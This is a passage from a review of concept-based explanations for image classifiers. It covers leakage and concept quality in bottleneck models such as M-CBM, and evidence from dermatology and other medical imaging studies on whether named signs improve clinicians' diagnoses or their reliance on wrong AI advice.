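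The experiment also compared the two models' weights. For the average species, the models shared 4.3 of the five attributes with the largest weights. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the added penalty, the leaky model shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way, and that critics need to specify which kind of interpretability it has lost.

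This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage, contrary to a previously common objection. The comparison of weights is less persuasive because, even if the five largest weights belong to named attributes, the 500 unnamed activations could contribute more to the logit in total. The 26-point gain in accuracy must come mostly from information that the 22 attributes don't contain.

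Both sides accept that an incomplete list of concepts forces a choice between accuracy and a full explanation. Choosing accuracy seems reasonable if the explanation shows how much of the logit comes from unnamed activations, as HU-MCD does for the part that its concepts miss. An explanation can't show this if the same information is in the decimals of a score called "black wings".

### Building the list from the network's own concepts

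De Santis and colleagues try to reduce the problem by starting with better concepts. Their bottleneck model, M-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained network. These should be easier to predict from the network's activations than concepts from a language model. GPT-4.1 names the concepts and labels images for them, but it is not allowed to use class names. The researchers also merge concepts whose names mean nearly the same thing.

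M-CBM learns its concept scores from GPT-4.1's labels instead of using the autoencoder's activations, because a name is only a guess at what an activation responds to. This ties the scores more closely to the names, though the labels are far from perfect. In a test on CUB's attributes, GPT-4.1's labels matched the human labels 69.5% of the time when it labelled 25 images at once and 74.0% when it labelled one at a time. Some of the mismatches come from mistakes in the human labels. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370.

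### Five contributing concepts

A sparse last layer computes the labels. To measure how many concepts it relies on, De Santis and colleagues define the number of contributing concepts (NCC). The contribution of concept *k* to a logit is the size of its score times its weight, $u_k = |z_k w_k|$. Let $u_{(1)}$ be the largest contribution, $u_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. For one image and one class, the count is the smallest $\kappa$ that satisfies

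$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge 0.95 \sum_k u_k$$

The NCC is the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution, averaged over all images and classes.

For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for "gray body with white underparts" and 1.6 for "white wingbars on gray wings". Two smaller ones were 0.3 and 0.23. If the other 273 concepts contribute nothing, the total is 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The top three add up to 7.99 and the top four to 8.29, so it takes four concepts to reach 95%.

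The model uses an average of five concepts per prediction, and a difficult image can use more, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes five as the limit. Different images can also use different concepts, so the bird model uses 271 concepts overall at an NCC of 5. An earlier measure, which counts the nonzero weights for each class, would have limited a model with three classes to 15 concepts in total.

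The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5. DN-CBM takes its concepts from CLIP, and VLG-CBM gets its labels from an object detector.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | not tested |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

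M-CBM is the most accurate of the bottleneck models on all three collections, but it is 3.0 points behind the original network on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. The gaps are 2.5, 3.9 and 2.5 points when averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts.

### Bird pizza

M-CBM's higher accuracy could come from leakage, so it doesn't by itself show that the concepts are better. The model sizes that De Santis and colleagues report are consistent with only one matrix in each stage, and the last layer works with raw scores, so M-CBM is linear too. On ImageNet it has 2,648 concepts for 2,048 activations, so without a limit on how many concepts contribute, it could collapse in the same way as the models with Roman law terms.

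De Santis and colleagues tested this on birds by replacing the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images. At an NCC of 3 to 5, the real concepts were more accurate, though the nonsense phrases still did much better than chance. At 10 or more, the nonsense phrases did about as well as the real concepts. The method therefore needs the tight limit, and its better accuracy at looser limits is weaker evidence for it.

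A tight limit on the number of concepts per decision doesn't help if the labels reveal the class, as they do in the original VLG-CBM. That model looks for each concept only in certain classes, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. With random words, it nearly matched the original network while using only one or two concepts per decision. For the comparison in the table, De Santis and colleagues modified VLG-CBM to look for every concept in every photograph. They left out ImageNet because this would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

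The quality of the names and labels also affects M-CBM's accuracy. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. InternVL3.5 produced more generic names, so more concepts were merged. They suggest that bird classification may be more prone to leakage, in which case poor labels would reduce accuracy less.

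### The bride in the bridegroom

The lists also differ in how much they explain. DN-CBM predicted the wrong species for the photograph of the shrike, and its leading concepts included "kramer" and "flea". For a photograph from ImageNet's "bridegroom" class, LF-CBM listed "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom", which nearly repeats the label.

M-CBM's most important concept for the bridegroom was "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", which contributed 4.07 to the logit. The man's suit contributed 1.62. Like the jersey in basketball photographs, the bride is a reasonable cue for a network to learn, since brides and bridegrooms usually appear together. A list of concepts written from the class name might easily leave her out. The explanation suggests testing the model on a bridegroom standing alone.

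More recent methods also try to use fewer concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds its list one concept at a time. Each round, it adds the concept that best accounts for the mistakes on images where the bottleneck model disagrees with a classifier that has no bottleneck. The finished model uses few concepts for easy images and more for hard ones, and its accuracy stays close to that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Because this procedure selects concepts for their effect on accuracy, it could also favour concepts that leak. A comparison with nonsense names would therefore be as useful here as it was for M-CBM.

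## Concept explanations in skin cancer diagnosis

A list of concepts is useful to a doctor only if it leads to better decisions. Skin cancer is a good field for testing this because dermatologists already diagnose melanoma, the cause of most skin cancer deaths, by looking for named signs. They examine a spot through a lighted magnifier and check for an irregular pigment network, black dots near the edge or grey patterns. Researchers can train a classifier to report the same signs and mark where they are, so that a doctor can check each one. The TCAV study of diabetic retinopathy also used doctors' signs as concepts, but TCAV scores describe a whole class, and a doctor needs an explanation of one patient's lesion.

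Explanations in this field are still mostly pictures. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, of which 17 used images and 8 used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) warns that a dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma in a highlighted area will assume that the classifier used it, when it may have used a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

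### Fourteen dermatologists explain 3,611 pictures

Chanda and colleagues listed ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus, or mole. They then gave 14 dermatologists 3,611 pictures of melanomas and moles with their biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The dermatologists chose the signs that explained each diagnosis and outlined them in the picture. At least two dermatologists annotated each lesion.

A ResNet-50 learned to score the signs from these answers. The system labels a lesion "melanoma" if it detects at least two melanoma signs, so it is a concept bottleneck model whose second stage simply counts. Training also used the outlines. For each sign, the researchers compared the network's Grad-CAM map *A* with the dermatologists' outline *H*, using a measure of overlap called the Dice coefficient:

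$$D(A, H) = \frac{2\sum_p A_p H_p}{\sum_p A_p + \sum_p H_p}$$

where *p* runs over the pixels. If $L_C$ is the error in the sign scores and $\bar{D}$ is the average overlap, training minimises

$$L = L_C + 10\,(1 - \bar{D})$$

The system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on melanomas and on moles) of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Reporting signs therefore did not appear to reduce accuracy here, whereas M-CBM lost 6.6 points on skin lesions.

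The explanation names each sign, describes the evidence for it as strong or weak, and outlines the area where the Grad-CAM map is brightest. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected the usual coloured heat maps because the maps covered the lesion.

### Three rounds with the same lesions

In 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, completed a study in three rounds. Each clinician diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's label in the second, and saw both the label and the explanation in the third. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and nobody told the clinicians that the lesions were the same.

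Seeing the system's label raised the clinicians' average balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it by a further 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the label alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. They would have scored about 81% if they had copied the system's label every time.

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
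|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's decision (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. The average ratings in the table, which combine the figures for certain and uncertain predictions, rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% although the average rating is unchanged. The increases in confidence and trust were statistically significant but small.

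Clinicians trusted a melanoma label slightly more when the system's signs matched those they had chosen in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The system's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, because one of the 14 dermatologists had chosen that term for most of the moles. Many of the clinicians disagreed with this explanation.

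### A small gain in the second study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists, 16 lesions each and an improved classifier. This time the explanation significantly improved balanced accuracy, from 79.9% with the label alone to 82.7% with the label and explanation. The gain of 2.8 points is less than half a lesion per dermatologist. The dermatologists did no round without AI, so the study doesn't measure the gain from the label.

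The researchers offer several reasons why the explanation helped more than before. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence or trust. The classifier was more accurate, at 86.5%. It also showed only the sign it was most confident about, whereas the researchers say the earlier system showed every sign it had predicted, including doubtful ones. (The 2024 paper describes this differently. According to its methods section, the system marked a doubtful sign only if it had found nothing stronger.)

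The order of the rounds may be another reason. In both studies, the explanation came last, when clinicians had already seen the same lesions at least once. Chanda and colleagues think this matters little because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the research they cite is about radiology. Even a doctor who doesn't remember a lesion may have become more used to the task. Giving half of the participants the explanation first would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of repetition. The same problem affects the gain from the label in the first study.

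The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With the label alone, their gaze stopped 14.2 times on average when they agreed with the system and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With the explanation, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists evidently looked more closely at disputed cases, but eye movements can't show whether they were checking the explanation or were confused by it.

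### Doctors who change the scores

Koh and colleagues had only simulated corrections to a concept bottleneck model's scores. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology change such scores. Each diagnosed ten images with a model that scored 22 signs and correctly diagnosed 70% of the images in the study.

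Seven of the 12 changed any scores. They made 93 changes, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Across this study and a larger one in which other people played blackjack, Furby and colleagues found that participants' decisions became more like the model's without becoming significantly more accurate, and that their trust was sometimes misplaced. The dermatology study can't show what the signs contributed, because every participant could both see and change them, as Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*

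### Fetal age and lung scans

Studies of other medical images also find that most of the gain comes from the prediction. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with a model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw matching prototypes from earlier scans, though the last improvement was not significant. Their confidence rose slightly again, but trust did not.

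Results for individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without the prototypes and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, and some of the others got worse. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Nicolson and colleagues also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They count reliance as appropriate if a clinician relies on the model when its estimate is better than their own and doesn't when it is worse. Clinicians' reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

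Saliency maps, like named concepts, can help experts. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. No study here directly compares saliency maps with named concepts on the same diagnostic task.

Many studies collect experts' opinions of explanations without measuring the experts' decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists said that explanations, including ones based on concepts, made them more willing to adopt a simulated AI system for lung cancer. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists rated reports based on a lesion's asymmetry, border and colour. Favourable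 ratings like these show that experts find an explanation plausible, but not that it improves their diagnoses.

### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but some later ones were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

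Named signs could reduce this problem or make it worse. If a system reports black dots at the edge of a lesion and there are none, a dermatologist has a reason to reject its label. But if there is a faint speck at the edge, the explanation may persuade the dermatologist to count it as a sign of melanoma.

The 2024 melanoma study weakly supports the second possibility. Clinicians agreed with wrong labels 63.0% of the time without an explanation and 67.9% of the time with one. The estimate is imprecise because each clinician saw fewer than three wrong labels on average, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9.

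This would help explain why accuracy hardly changed. If the system was right about 81% of the time, agreement with its correct labels must have risen from roughly 80% to 82%. That adds about 1.5 points to accuracy, and the extra agreement with wrong labels subtracts about 0.9. The explanation seems to have made the system's advice a little more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the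 deliberately wrong predictions. The study with mixed results tested prototypes, which made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

According to the review's tables, none of the six studies used TCAV or a concept bottleneck model. The two that found an improvement used explanations designed to counter overreliance, such as contrasting ones. Simply listing the signs that support a label doesn't do this.

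Some evidence, however, suggests that explanations can help people reject a model's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also notes that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the recommendations when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Bogani and colleagues asked lay people to judge whether emails were fraudulent. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label. They found no such significant difference when people identified sparrows.

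It is not yet known whether showing clinicians the signs behind a skin cancer label helps them reject wrong labels. A study could test this by showing them many more wrong labels, with the signs for some and without them for others, and recording how often they reject each kind.

### Textbook signs are not proof

The signs reported by the 2024 system matched those chosen by clinicians about as well as clinicians' choices matched each other. The average Dice coefficient was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians. Both figures are low, and the second shows that even experts who share a list of signs often explain the same lesion differently.

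Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. A score called "grey patterns" can match dermatologists' answers while depending on something else in the image, just as a bird model's wing score can depend on the bird's head.

Chanda and colleagues found that their system's Grad-CAM maps were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. They conclude that the ordinary network had learned more false associations. However, the system was trained to produce maps that matched the dermatologists' outlines, which partly explains the higher ratio. The researchers also scrambled the highlighted pixels and measured the change in the network's output. This tests whether the area affects the output, but not whether the named sign does. Removing only the black dots from a picture, or adding a ruler, would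 be more informative.

The 2025 system has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs so that it can learn from pictures without marked signs. This improved its accuracy, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the signs. The system could call a lesion a melanoma because of its colour and also report black dots that had no influence on the label. The study with the better result for explanations therefore used explanations that are less certain to reflect how the system reached its diagnosis. Such explanations can still help a dermatologist by pointing out a real sign that the network did not use.

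### From half melanomas to one in thirty

According to the commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?*, studies like these measure performance on lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. Both melanoma studies used equal numbers of melanomas and moles. In practice, melanomas make up 2–5% of the lesions dermatologists assess, according to the meta-analysis *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*.

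This changes how often a melanoma label is right. Suppose a system correctly identifies 81% of melanomas and 81% of harmless lesions. In a study with equal numbers of each, 81% of its melanoma labels would be right. Among 1,000 patients' lesions, including 30 melanomas, it would flag 24 melanomas and 184 harmless lesions, so only about 12% of its melanoma labels would be right. A doctor who learned in the study how far to trust the system would trust those labels far too much, and a convincing list of signs could increase that trust further.

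Accuracy can also vary with the patients. The meta-analysis cites a study of harmless lesions on the hands and feet of Black patients, in which AI systems set to catch 95% of cancers correctly identified at most 4.3% of the lesions as harmless. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed 1,230 lesions in specialist clinics. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but its diagnosis matched the later laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases, partly because its makers had designed it to err on the side of suspecting cancer.

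Doctors may also behave differently at work. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations with patients in real time. The 45 emergency physicians in that study saw an accurate AI system's predictions and Grad-CAM maps but did not change their diagnoses.
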